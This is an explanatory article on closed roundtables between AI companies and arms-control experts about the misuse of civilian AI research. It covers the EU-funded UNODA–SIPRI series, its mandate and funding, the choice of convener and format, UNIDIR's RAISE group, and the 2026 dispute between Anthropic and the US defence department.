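# Roundtables between AI companies and arms-control experts on the misuse of civilian AI research

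## What these roundtables are and why they began

Roundtables between AI companies and arms-control experts are closed meetings about how people could use civilian AI research for weapons, cyberattacks or political manipulation. UN bodies, research institutes, governments and companies have held such meetings since 2022. The main example is a series that ran between 2022 and 2025 with European Union funding. Its organisers were UNODA, the UN's Office for Disarmament Affairs, and SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which is an independent body that studies conflict and armaments. Others have since used the same format, including UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, which held a closed meeting with companies at a summit on military AI.

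Companies took part in two kinds of meeting in the UNODA–SIPRI series. In private sector roundtables, their representatives spoke only with the organisers, while multi-stakeholder dialogues also included academics, civil society groups and people from government or arms control. According to UNODA's *AI experts from around the world connect for a multi-stakeholder dialogue* (2023), one such dialogue brought 15 experts together for two days in September 2023. They discussed which trends in AI research might endanger peace and security, and what developers could do about them. The meeting ran under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it or who attended.

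Participants' comments at the roundtables inform guidance and reports. The fullest of these is *Addressing the Risks That Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* by Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink (2025), which draws on six private sector roundtables, seven multi-stakeholder dialogues, two public panels and nine events for students and professors. Participants do not sign any agreement, and the Council of the European Union ruled out new standards, principles or regulation when it agreed to fund the work in its *Council Decision on Union support for the implementation of a project* (2022).

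### Arms control, non-proliferation and dual-use

Arms control means agreements and practices that limit the development, holding or use of weapons. States usually make these agreements with one another, as they did in banning chemical weapons and anti-personnel landmines. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Research and Innovation for International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Brockmann and Richards, 2020) describes the usual sequence, in which somebody identifies a problem with a weapon, states agree on limits, and each government then makes its own companies and universities comply. Non-proliferation is the effort to stop weapons, and the materials and knowledge needed to make them, from spreading to more states or groups. Its everyday tool is the export control, which requires a company to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad.

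Civilian AI is AI research and products made for non-military purposes. It concerns arms-control specialists because much of it is dual-use, a term with three meanings. The US Office of Technology Assessment coined the term in the 1990s for the technologies behind weapons of mass destruction, which also have peaceful purposes. In export control, it now covers anything with both civilian and military uses. In wider debates about technology and society, it covers anything with a good intended purpose and a harmful use its makers did not intend. For example, software used to clone a politician's voice and deceive voters is dual-use only in this broad sense, because that use is not military. The roundtables needed the broad sense because they covered political manipulation and cybercrime as well as weapons.

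### Misuse, accidents and structural risk

Misuse is the deliberate use of a technology in a way its makers did not intend and would consider harmful. Analysts used to contrast it only with accidents. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) called for attention to structural risks as well. They argued that some dangers, such as AI's possible effect on the stability of nuclear deterrence, require neither malice nor a system failure.

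In 2025 Boulanin and colleagues used the same division. An accidental risk comes from using a system as intended. The system may fail, as when a software fault makes a self-driving car crash, but it can also do harm while working as designed, as when social media algorithms deepen political polarisation by showing people what they like. A structural risk comes from the progress of AI as a whole. For instance, rapid automation might bring unemployment and unrest, or one state's lead in AI might push its rivals towards military countermeasures. Misuse is the easiest of the three to raise with a company, because it involves a specific user's actions and a product that the company can change.

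Slovakia's 2023 parliamentary election is the usual political example. Two days before the vote, a fake audio recording appeared in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the pro-European party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss electoral fraud with the journalist Monika Tódová. Both quickly denied it, but the clip came out during the legal silence period, when the media may not discuss election news. *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax* (Kőváry Sólymos, 2023) reports that tens of thousands of people heard it. Šimečka lost to Robert Fico, who had promised to end military support for Ukraine, and commentators asked whether a deepfake had swung an election for the first time.

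The fake clip probably did not decide the election, at least not alone. *Beyond the deepfake hype* (De Nadal and Jančárik, 2024) points out that distrustful Fico supporters were unwilling to talk to pollsters, so the polls likely overstated Šimečka's lead. Only 18 per cent of Slovaks trusted their government before the vote, and years of pro-Russian disinformation had made the audience receptive. No one has firmly established that Russia was directly involved in the clip. The case does show that somebody could put a convincing fake in front of a large audience when correcting it was hardest.

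The cyber example comes from Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models. Its report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, its coding tool, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. The victims included health care providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The Japan Times (2025) reported ransom demands of $75,000 to $500,000 in cryptocurrency, but Anthropic said some were higher. The company banned the accounts, built a new screening tool and passed technical details to the authorities. It judged that attacks like this would have needed a team without AI.

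Most of what the public knows about the extortion case comes from Anthropic, because only the company could see what the user was doing with the model. This gives arms-control specialists a practical reason to want companies at the roundtables. The misuse that companies report also overlaps more with the specialists' own work than it once did. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) includes cases of biological misuse and conventional weapons development as well as cybercrime.

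The standard case in the physical world is the small commercial drone. Makers sell them for farming or photography, and increasingly equip them with software that can navigate without a pilot and follow people or objects. Armed forces and other armed groups quickly exploited those features, on a massive scale in Ukraine. DJI, the Chinese firm that leads the market, has publicly opposed any combat use of its products. In *Navigating the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Righetti and Boulanin say this adaptation happened because drones and parts are cheap and software and designs are freely available. They also grant that it can be seen as having empowered Ukrainians to defend their country.

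This definition of misuse is awkward because it depends on what the maker wanted. A soldier resisting an invasion misuses a drone if its manufacturer forbids combat use, but an army that buys the same capability from a willing supplier is not misusing it, whatever the army does with it.

Boulanin and colleagues argue that AI deserves separate treatment because it lowers the skill an attacker needs, lets an attacker work on a much larger scale, and might introduce new ways to do harm. They acknowledge that almost any technology can serve a violent purpose, and note that ISIS once favoured Toyota pick-up trucks. The extortion case fits the points about skill and scale well. Boulanin and colleagues are more tentative about new kinds of harm, and cite an experiment in which researchers showed that generative AI could design new toxic molecules.

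### Why treaties and export controls fit AI badly

The European External Action Service, the EU's diplomatic service, drafted the proposal for the series, *Promoting Responsible Innovation in AI for Peace and Security* (2022). The proposal gave several reasons why existing arms-control efforts might not cope with the misuse of civilian AI. Algorithms and data are intangible and change fast, and a developer can put code online for the whole world in an afternoon without anything physical passing through customs. Private firms lead the research and want to protect their algorithms, so governments cannot simply inspect or withhold the technology as they might with something from a state laboratory. People with the skill and equipment to repurpose civilian AI live all over the world, so refusing one buyer achieves much less than it would with a rare material.

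The treaty process has its own problems, which Boulanin and colleagues described in 2020. Negotiators do best with a well-defined weapon, but AI is part of many systems, only some of them dangerous. UN forums divide their work by type of weapon, while AI could affect nuclear, chemical, biological, conventional and cyber capabilities. The talks are also slow. States began discussing lethal autonomous weapons in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty on arms that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm, and by 2020 they still disagreed on what an autonomous weapon was. The major powers had little faith in each other's commitment to arms control, and none wanted to slow its own AI work.

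The older tools still have some use. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which a group of states coordinates controls on arms and dual-use exports, already covers some neural-network technology. Most export control systems also have a catch-all clause, which lets a government stop the transfer of any item when it knows or suspects that the end use is harmful. But the clause only works if somebody recognises the suspicious customer. Compliance officers have well-established lists of warning signs for chemical, biological, nuclear and conventional weapons, but far less guidance for AI. A useful list for AI would need both arms-control specialists, who know how weapons buyers behave, and developers, who know what their systems can do.

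### The gap between civilian and military talks

Diplomats had dealt with military and civilian AI separately. The CCW talks and the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) covered AI that armed forces develop. Negotiators of the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement on digital cooperation, largely left out the weaponisation of civilian AI because military uses were beyond its scope. Civilian products that somebody turns into weapons therefore had no obvious place in either set of talks.

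The Compact came too late to prompt the UNODA–SIPRI series, but the same split was visible earlier. In 2020 Boulanin and colleagues cited a count of at least 160 sets of principles or guidelines for responsible AI from companies, universities and governments. These typically did not address military use. The few exceptions they found came from the military side, including the US Department of Defense and the arms company Thales.

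Civilian developers stayed away partly because they put problems such as bias and privacy first, and many knew little about what armed forces might do with their work. Companies also worried that speaking about military AI would bring bad publicity and cost them sales or funding. Leonard Günzel, an engineer who wrote for the series' blog, recalled a colleague saying that a project partner could take their yellow research robot, paint it grey and sell it to the military. To Günzel and many classmates, larger ethical questions had "seemed to be someone else's responsibility", and their degree programme had not required an ethics course.

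One engineer's recollection is weak evidence, but the organisers saw the same thing more widely. The European External Action Service wrote in 2022 that civilian AI workers were too often unaware of the security implications of their work, or hesitant to join arms-control discussions. Later in the project, the disarmament office UNODA still described the technical community in *Doing Innovation Responsibly* as often unaware, under-engaged or unsure of its role. Teaching may fix unawareness, but a manager who already understands the risk and hesitates for fear of bad publicity needs somewhere private to talk.

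### SIPRI's 2020 proposal

In November 2020, a SIPRI report by Boulanin and colleagues recommended that states and regional organisations such as the EU create forums to serve as "safe spaces", where companies, particularly civilian ones, could share their expertise and views without fear for their reputation or business. The German foreign ministry funded the report, which followed interviews and a two-day online workshop held under the Chatham House Rule. Charles Ovink, who peer-reviewed the report, wrote the 2025 account of the roundtable series with Boulanin and Jules Palayer, so some of the main writers on the format were involved from the start.

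The EU-funded series grew out of the UN Secretary-General's 2018 pledge to work with scientists, engineers and industry on responsible innovation. UNODA responded to the pledge with a pilot project for university students in the Asia–Pacific region. It chose students over firms because its staff knew that companies had little incentive to attend disarmament events, and judged it easier and more effective in the long run to reach engineers before they took jobs. The EU-funded series kept the student workshops and added the companies.

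Responsible innovation means assessing and reducing the possible harms of research or a product while it is still in development. A team considers what good and bad uses people might find for its work, estimates how likely and how serious the harms are, and changes the design or the terms of release accordingly. The team repeats these steps as the technology develops. Before the full-scale war in Ukraine, for example, DJI programmed no-fly zones into its drones' control software to limit their use in conflict areas and near critical infrastructure. The mass use of its drones in that war suggests that such measures have limited effect.

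Responsible innovation was attractive for arms control because developers could act before anyone had built a weapon and before states had agreed on a rule. It was also voluntary, so governments and firms that were wary of regulation had less to fear from discussing it. Boulanin and colleagues acknowledged that nobody enforces responsible innovation, that organisations practise it in different ways, and that they may adopt only the restraints that suit their interests.

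The purpose of the meetings changed somewhat between the proposal and the project. In 2020 the concern was the military use of AI, and companies were to bring technical knowledge to discussions among states. By 2022 the European External Action Service was writing about the diversion and misuse of civilian AI by "irresponsible actors", including malicious non-state groups. It now wanted the companies themselves to add questions of peace and security to the risk checks they already ran on their products.

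## Setting the mandate, the convener and the funding

A roundtable needs a mandate, which sets out what the meeting is for and what it may not do; a convener, which invites the participants and answers for the result; and a funder. EU governments settled all three for the UNODA–SIPRI series in Council Decision (CFSP) 2022/2269, adopted on 18 November 2022. The decision falls under the EU's common foreign and security policy (CFSP), in which member states normally decide unanimously, so a single government could have blocked the project.

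### What the Council agreed to fund

The Council of the European Union wanted more of the civilian AI community to help reduce the risk of its work being diverted or misused. Diversion means a product or knowledge reaches someone other than its intended user. The organisers were to explain how decisions about developing and releasing AI affect this risk, promote responsible innovation as a way to reduce it, and connect civilian efforts with the arms-control work already going on between governments.

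An annex divided the work into three projects. Project 1 was to produce a handbook, about ten podcasts and nine or ten blog posts for people who work in AI. Project 2 was to consist of four regional workshops for students and teachers, each pairing an EU university with one from another part of the world, followed by an international workshop to refine the teaching activities. Companies took part mainly through Project 3, which allowed for up to six private sector roundtables and up to nine multi-stakeholder dialogues, two of them open to the public. All of these meetings were to take place online, and the organisers held all six roundtables. Project 3 also included a public report and events to spread the findings.

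This plan changed little between proposal and adoption. The annex to the Council of the European Union's *Decyzja Rady (WPZiB) 2022/2269* (2022), the Polish edition of the adopted decision, has the same three projects, ceilings and 36-month duration as the October 2022 project document. The accompanying draft decision, the European External Action Service's *Proposal of the High Representative of the Union* (2022), left the sum blank and named only UNODA as the author of the quarterly progress reports. The final text made SIPRI jointly responsible for them.

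The Council granted €1,782,285.71, or a little under €600,000 a year. It did not divide the sum between the three projects, so the decision does not show what a roundtable cost. For comparison, the Council of the European Union (2022) gave UNIDIR €1,234,011 in a separate decision for a project on technology and security that the institute was to carry out alone.

The EU's High Representative for foreign affairs was responsible for the project, and UNODA carried it out with SIPRI's support. The European Commission supervised the spending through a contribution agreement with UNODA, and the project's 36 months ran from the date of that agreement. UNODA also had to publicise the EU's funding. The Council was to evaluate the project on the basis of the quarterly reports, so it relied heavily on the organisers' own account. The annex required surveys before and after the student workshops, but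 set no similar test for the roundtables.

The project was due to finish around the end of 2025. That October UNODA asked for more time, and in December the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2025/2539* (2025) extended it from 36 months to 39, until 31 March 2026, at no extra cost. UNODA had struggled to bring in a sufficiently diverse group, partly because participants from the Global South had growing difficulty getting visas. It planned to use the extra months for an event in the Global South for AI developers and policy specialists. The rest of the mandate was unchanged. Visa trouble affects in-person workshops much more than online meetings, so the extension is not a sign that companies were reluctant to take part.

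### The clause against new standards

The project was meant to add coverage of peace and security risks to existing civilian work on responsible innovation, and to teach people about what governments were already doing. Under Article 1(3) of the decision, it is not intended to establish "any new standards, principles or regulation", or to enter areas that belong to the member states. The Council did not explain this clause, and no company has publicly said that the clause led it to attend, so what follows about its effects is partly inference.

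The clause removed an obvious reason for governments to object. Defence and arms control are sensitive national powers, and some states would not have wanted a UN office and a research institute to draft rules on AI with EU money. The October draft protected the competence of "States" in general, while Article 1(3) of the adopted text refers to "Member States". The change may just be standard EU drafting, but it is consistent with EU governments mainly guarding their own powers. The annex kept the broader wording, which also gave some reassurance to countries outside the EU.

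Article 1(3) helped companies in a similar way. The EU was negotiating its AI Act in 2022, and a company lawyer could easily have seen an EU-funded meeting about dangerous uses of AI as a step towards more regulation. Under the article, a company could send someone without accepting that its products were dangerous or that arms-control bodies had any say over them. Nobody would ask the representative to sign anything, so the company did not need to agree a negotiating position beforehand. This probably made it easier to send engineers or safety staff as well as lobbyists.

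The drawback was that no commitment could come out of the roundtables. The hope, according to the annex, was that companies would understand the risks better, feel some ownership of them, and build responsible innovation into their existing risk management. But no company had to promise to do this, and nobody was responsible for checking. If several companies had offered to screen certain customers more strictly provided their competitors did the same, UNODA and SIPRI, as organisers, could have reported the idea, but their mandate would not have allowed them to turn it into a shared rule.

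This is a serious limitation, because the organisers came to think that voluntary action was not enough. In their 2025 report, Boulanin and colleagues describe AI risk management as a collective action problem, in which a careful company bears costs that its rivals can avoid. They conclude that governments need to intervene and coordinate internationally so that minimum standards apply to everyone. The series ended with this call but had no authority to set such standards itself. The clause did not stop the report's authors from arguing for them, but they published the argument as their own view and not that of SIPRI, UNODA or the EU.

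The Council could have written a narrower clause that ruled out binding regulation but let participants agree on voluntary principles. Some companies might then have stayed away, or sent lawyers to make sure that nothing was agreed. The broad exclusion was probably the right choice for a first round of meetings with people who were nervous about attending. It is harder to justify for a second round with the same companies, when the organisers already know them and have heard their views.

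### Who should call the meeting

The European External Action Service argued that UNODA and SIPRI were "uniquely positioned" to bring together people in AI from Africa, the Asia–Pacific, Europe and the Americas. It also cited their experience with other dual-use fields, including biotechnology. The proposal was meant to win approval for these two bodies and did not compare them with others, so there is reason for some caution about the word "uniquely". Companies, industry bodies and governments can also convene roundtables, and each has advantages that a UN office lacks. The ratings below are judgements based on what each kind of body can do and whom it depends on.

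| Convener | Neutrality | Access to firms | Access to secrets | Power to follow up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN office | High | Medium | Low | Low: can report to states but cannot bind firms |
| Research institute | High, depending on its funders | Medium | Low | Low: can publish and invite firms back |
| Company co-sponsor | Low | High, though rivals may stay away | High for its own products only | High for its own products only |
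| Industry body | Medium | High among its members | Medium | Medium: can set conditions of membership |
| Government | Low, especially for foreign firms | High where it regulates or buys | High | High: can use laws and contracts |

UNODA serves all UN member states, so a Chinese or American company can accept its invitation without appearing to take sides. But it has trouble attracting companies, which is why it had turned to students in its earlier pilot. SIPRI can publish more freely than a UN office, and its researchers had already interviewed people in the field for their 2020 report. But it works from open sources. Neither body has any right to see a company's unpublished test results or a government's intelligence, so in a closed meeting they learn only what the participants choose to tell them.

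A company that co-sponsors a meeting, as Microsoft has done with UNIDIR, brings money, technical knowledge and contacts. The sponsor can also act quickly on what it hears, because it controls its own products. But competitors may suspect that it has shaped the agenda, and they are unlikely to discuss their weaknesses in front of it.

Industry bodies can reach many companies at once, and their staff know whom to invite and how companies already assess risk. The European External Action Service wanted to reach the private sector through two organisations of roughly this kind: the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association that also writes technical standards, and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit group that includes companies, academics and civil society. But an association that depends on its members for money has little reason to embarrass them,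 and most industry bodies have no particular knowledge of weapons.

Governments are in the strongest position to follow up on a roundtable because they can legislate, write conditions into contracts and brief people with security clearances on actual threats. But when a government hosts, a company may say less to officials who could regulate it, investigate it or cancel its contract.

UNODA and SIPRI were therefore suitable conveners for a mandate limited to discussion. They would be a poor choice for a meeting about classified threats, and they would not be enough if the aim were an enforceable promise. UNODA may be neutral between states, but the participants knew that the EU was paying and was about to regulate many of them. The clause against new standards helped to separate the EU's roles as funder and regulator.

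### The limit to civilian AI

The Council also confined the project to civilian AI. This kept the roundtables away from national defence policy and the separate UN talks on autonomous weapons, and made the invitation easier to accept for companies that wanted no association with the military. The restriction worked best while civilian AI companies were fairly distinct from arms suppliers, a distinction that became less clear while the series was still running.

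In July 2025 the US Department of Defense signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract documents that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. The companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes ranging from "warfighting" and automated decision-making to logistics and intelligence. These prototypes became the basis for AI tools that the department now uses on its classified networks. All four agreements provided for sharing information in both directions. The government heavily redacted many of the documents, so the full terms are still not public.

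An AI company can now both help prevent misuse and supply the armed forces. These roles need not conflict, since a company can sell to one country's military and still try to keep its models away from terrorists. But they change what a roundtable can cover, because the definition of misuse depends on what the maker intended. A roundtable with a civilian mandate would discuss a criminal who uses a chatbot to plan an attack, but could leave out an army that uses the same underlying model to choose targets.

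It also affects how other participants see the company. A government expert from a rival country may doubt that a US defence contractor's technical advice is neutral, and the company's staff may not be free to discuss classified work. A convener can reduce these problems by asking companies to declare their defence contracts in advance and by stating in the mandate whether military sales can be discussed. The 2022 decision did neither, which is understandable given its date.

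### The dispute between Anthropic and the US defence department

One of the four contracts, Anthropic's, broke down in 2026 over how far a supplier may restrict the military's use of its model. Anthropic had been willing to work with the armed forces. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that it was the first frontier AI company to put its models on the US government's classified networks, where officials used Claude for work such as intelligence analysis. ("Department of War" is the Trump administration's name for the defence department.) But the company's terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

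Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a later court opinion, traces the conflict to January 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February, Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and demanded that the company accept such a term by 27 February. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

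According to DW, the department's spokesman Sean Parnell said that it had no interest in the two things Anthropic feared: mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, and autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. On this view, the law already set the limits, and a private company should not add more. Amodei agreed that military decisions belong to the department, but argued that in a few cases AI could undermine democratic values. Fortune (2026) quoted the company's complaint that the latest contract wording had made "virtually no progress" on its two concerns. Another Fortune (2026) article reported that the company also believed the wording would let the department disregard the safeguards at will, and suggested that the disagreement might stem from different understandings of "autonomous" and "surveillance". States at the UN had also struggled to agree on a definition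 of an autonomous weapon.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), President Trump and Hegseth then took action against Anthropic on 27 February and 3 March. They designated it a supply chain risk to national security, ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. No American company had received this designation before, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). Anthropic sued in two federal courts on 9 March.

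Anthropic needed two cases because Hegseth had used two different laws, as the company explained in its appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026). The courts have reached opposite results. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked one designation in March and struck it down in August. She called the government's record "slim" and found that officials had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views on AI safety. She also found that they had no "articulable basis to believe that Anthropic would actually sabotage its model" (quoted in ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

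The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, considered the other designation and in April refused to suspend it while the case continued. According to MeriTalk, the court weighed a limited financial risk to one company against judges' interference in how the department obtains AI during an active military conflict. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority rejected the claim of retaliation and accepted Hegseth's argument that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and cause an important operation to fail. Anthropic maintained that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. It said the designation had cost it billions of dollars in lost business.

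Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In her view, a contractor that is "honest and upfront" about enforcing its restrictions does not pose the kind of risk that the law covers. She would have reserved the label for something more like hidden sabotage. The disagreement matters to any company that sets limits on its products, because in the majority's view an openly stated restriction can itself make a supplier unreliable.

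On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree. Meanwhile, the department has been replacing Claude. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported in September that the move away from Anthropic's models on classified systems was nearly complete.

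The ruling may also affect what companies are willing to say at a roundtable. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that contractors could become more careful about publicising disagreements with the department. That strengthens the case for closed meetings and for asking companies beforehand whether they want officials from a government that buys their products to attend. A company willing to explain to UNODA which military uses it refuses, and why, might not do so in front of its largest customer.

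## Choosing the format and the participants

What a company will say depends on who else is listening, so a convener has to settle the format before sending invitations. It must decide whether to meet in private or in public, with companies alone or with others, once or repeatedly, and online or in person. UNODA and SIPRI tried most of these options, although the Council decision had already specified that their roundtables and dialogues would be held online.

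### Closed or public meetings

A closed meeting suits subjects on which a company has something to lose. In spring 2025 UNODA and SIPRI held several closed online roundtables with major AI companies under the Chatham House Rule. Boulanin and colleagues report that the companies doubted whether a UN-led process or agency could be flexible enough to deal with AI. Such criticism is useful to a UN office, though awkward for a company to give. Privacy probably explains only part of this frankness, because OpenAI and Google had already published their views on how governments should regulate AI.

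The price is that outsiders have to trust the organisers' summary. Nobody else can check how many companies held a view, or how strongly.

On-the-record events reach people whom closed meetings leave out, especially diplomats. On 18 October 2024 UNODA, SIPRI and the EU organised a side event during the First Committee, the part of the UN General Assembly that deals with disarmament. According to UNODA's *Supporting AI practitioners in addressing critical risks* (2025), more than 60 people attended. One speaker was Chris Meserole, executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. He said companies were prepared to engage in responsible AI practices, and pointed to the major firms' recent work with the US government. Kerstin Vignard of the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Lab disputed the idea that innovation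 is inherently fragile or beneficial, and called for robust regulatory standards. The panellists agreed that AI needed regulatory oversight.

Sending the head of an industry body let the companies take part without having to answer for their own products. It also kept the discussion general. UNODA's account of the event doesn't discuss any particular model, customer or failed safeguard.

People sometimes speak bluntly in public. At a UNIDIR conference in March 2025, Mr Valli of the defence AI firm Comand AI told the audience, "We are a private company – we look for profitability as well". Global Issues' *AI's 'Oppenheimer moment'* (2025) also quotes him as saying that reliability is sometimes very hard to find, but he was speaking about the whole sector, which is much easier than admitting the same about one's own system.

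Public meetings also work well for teaching. In May 2024 UNODA and SIPRI held an open online discussion of what AI developers could learn from the biotechnology industry, which has dealt with dual-use research for longer. The speakers had no need for secrecy, and UNODA could post the recording.

### Companies alone or with others

The series began in September 2023 with a two-day online dialogue, which SIPRI announced as the first of two. It brought together fifteen experts from industry, academia, civil society and government. They mapped ways people might misuse civilian AI and considered how much its developers knew about these risks. UNODA listed the main issues they raised: the structural risks from how AI is developed, the way physical, digital and political risks can combine, and the need to educate people who work in AI. Neither organisation named the participants or their employers.

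Fifteen people can all speak at length in two days, and the mixture of backgrounds was useful while the organisers were still working out what to ask. The meeting produced a list of broad themes, but a group like this is less likely to find out how a particular company decides that a customer is suspicious. UNODA and SIPRI went on to hold as many dialogues as the Council allowed.

The main advantage of a mixed meeting is that other participants can contradict the companies. In dialogues in 2024, academics and civil society representatives said companies resisted international rules partly for economic reasons, such as the cost of compliance. In their own roundtables the following spring, the major companies gave a different explanation, questioning the UN's flexibility. Both explanations may be true, but because the two groups met separately, the organisers had to compare them and neither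 group had to reply to the other.

UNODA and SIPRI also separated companies by size, with an online roundtable for small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs). This was sensible because a large developer can employ biologists and chemists to test its models, while a small firm may have nobody who works on misuse. In a joint meeting, the small firms would probably have spent much of their time listening to others discuss tests they could not afford. On their own, they could admit that dual-use concerns were rarely a top priority and ask for simpler tools.

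### One meeting or several, online or in person

A single meeting suits a narrow question. OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley, for example, used one workshop in 2023 to list measures that might stop AI from causing a crisis between states. A series makes more sense when the technology is changing quickly or participants need time to trust each other, but it is slow to start. The AIxBio Global Forum, which deals with AI and biological risks, spent its first meeting on its own scope, structure and priorities. A series also needs steady funding. *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Afina and Persi Paoli, 2024), a policy brief for a UNIDIR roundtable, asked states, companies and foundations for seed money for 2024 and 2025 and for a longer-term source of support.

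Online meetings are cheap, avoid the visa problems that affected UNODA's workshops, and make it easier to bring together people from distant countries for a day or two. But participants have few chances to talk informally and cannot be sure who is listening off camera. These drawbacks matter more in a discussion of failed safeguards than in one about education.

Organisers can reduce the cost of meeting in person by choosing a place where the participants will be anyway. In June 2024 UNODA and SIPRI held a roundtable on teaching in Lisbon straight after a conference on trustworthy AI. UNIDIR did something similar in February 2026, inviting company representatives who were already in A Coruña, Spain, for the third REAIM summit on military AI. But this mostly reaches people who already go to such events, so it will miss companies such as small software firms with no interest in defence.

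### Four other formats

The organisers of four other efforts chose differently. UNIDIR's Roundtable for AI, Security and Ethics (RAISE) is a continuing group that deals with AI in security and defence. The 2023 workshop by OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab covered confidence-building measures, which are steps to stop states from misreading each other. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, runs the AIxBio Global Forum. The AI summits, which governments have hosted since 2023, are much larger.

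| Format | Members | Subject | Output | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE, since 2024 | Researchers, officials and some companies | AI in security and defence | Policy brief, public sessions and two conferences | Few leading AI developers among the public members |
| OpenAI–Berkeley workshop, 2023 | AI companies, academics, think tanks and officials | Preventing conflict between states | Published list of possible measures | No named author from a Chinese or Russian institution |
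| AIxBio Global Forum, since 2024 | More than 25 AI and biosecurity experts | Biological misuse of AI | Joint statement, reviews of new risks and technical guidance | Covers one kind of weapon |
| AI summits, since 2023 | Governments, companies and civil society | AI in general | Declarations and voluntary commitments | Priorities change with the host |

### UNIDIR's roundtable with Microsoft

UNIDIR and Microsoft launched RAISE in March 2024 at the Bellagio Center in Italy. UNIDIR invited mainly people from industry and research, plus a few government representatives because the second REAIM summit was approaching. Participants agreed on six subjects for further work: a shared knowledge base, trust, the human role in using AI, data practices, the management of systems throughout their life cycle, and the danger that AI could destabilise relations between states.

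Afina and Persi Paoli based recommendations on these subjects. They thought universal definitions were unattainable and warned that endless disagreement over them could delay progress, as it had in the early UN talks on autonomous weapons. They therefore proposed a regularly updated lexicon showing how different states use words such as "autonomy" and "control". They also wanted states to find incentives for companies and armed forces to follow agreed norms, and to base any "red lines" on evidence rather than exaggerated fears.

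UNIDIR has been good at getting the group's work in front of governments. It held the second meeting in Seoul on 4–6 September 2024, days before the REAIM summit in the same city, according to UNIDIR's *The Second Roundtable for AI, Security and Ethics (RAISE)* (2024). UNIDIR and Microsoft then ran a session on the six subjects at the summit. In October they took RAISE to New York for a First Committee side event, which UNIDIR advertised in *The roundtable for AI, security and ethics* (2024). The following year, the group organised a workshop at the Internet Governance Forum, a UN meeting on internet policy. The forum's *WS #123 Responsible AI in Security Governance Risks and Innovation* (2025) lists its partners as Microsoft, the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, Kenya's defence ministry and the International Committee of the Red Cross.

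RAISE also led to a much more open meeting, UNIDIR's Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics. UNIDIR first held it in March 2025, and held a second in Geneva on 18–19 June 2026, both in person and online. UNIDIR invited outsiders to propose talks and posters. The programme in *Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics 2026* (2026) included speakers from Palantir, IBM Consulting, Cisco, Microsoft and the European arms suppliers Helsing and Kongsberg, as well as diplomats from China, Russia, France, Brazil, Egypt and South Korea, but listed nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

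The conference followed the first informal UN exchanges on military AI, held in Geneva on 15–17 June. SIPRI reports that Boulanin discussed at a session there how the misuse of AI could help people produce weapons, including biological and chemical ones. States had set up these exchanges to discuss AI in armed forces, so without his contribution the misuse of AI might easily have been missing from them.

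At A Coruña in February 2026, four months before the second conference, UNIDIR and the UN human rights office launched a voluntary framework for how companies should behave when they work on military AI. Before the launch, they held their closed roundtable with industry, where participants discussed possible misuse of systems and gaps in how companies check them. UNIDIR was still looking for companies to help develop the framework, and promised that helping would not imply endorsement.

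RAISE's main weakness as a forum on the misuse of civilian AI is its membership. Of the 26 members named on UNIDIR's *RAISE* page, six hold company positions. Two are from Microsoft, and the others are from Hitachi America, Fujitsu's defence business and the smaller firms Advai and Cassi AI. Some members have chosen not to be listed, so other AI developers may belong. But a chatbot company that avoids defence work has little obvious reason to join a group that began with the military domain, and Microsoft's sponsorship may put off its rivals.

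### The workshop on confidence-building measures

Confidence-building measures became common during the Cold War. They include telephone lines between rival governments, exchanges of data on troop movements, and invitations to observe military exercises that another country might mistake for preparations to attack. At the 2023 workshop, participants heard presentations, then worked in small groups to design similar measures for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind systems such as ChatGPT.

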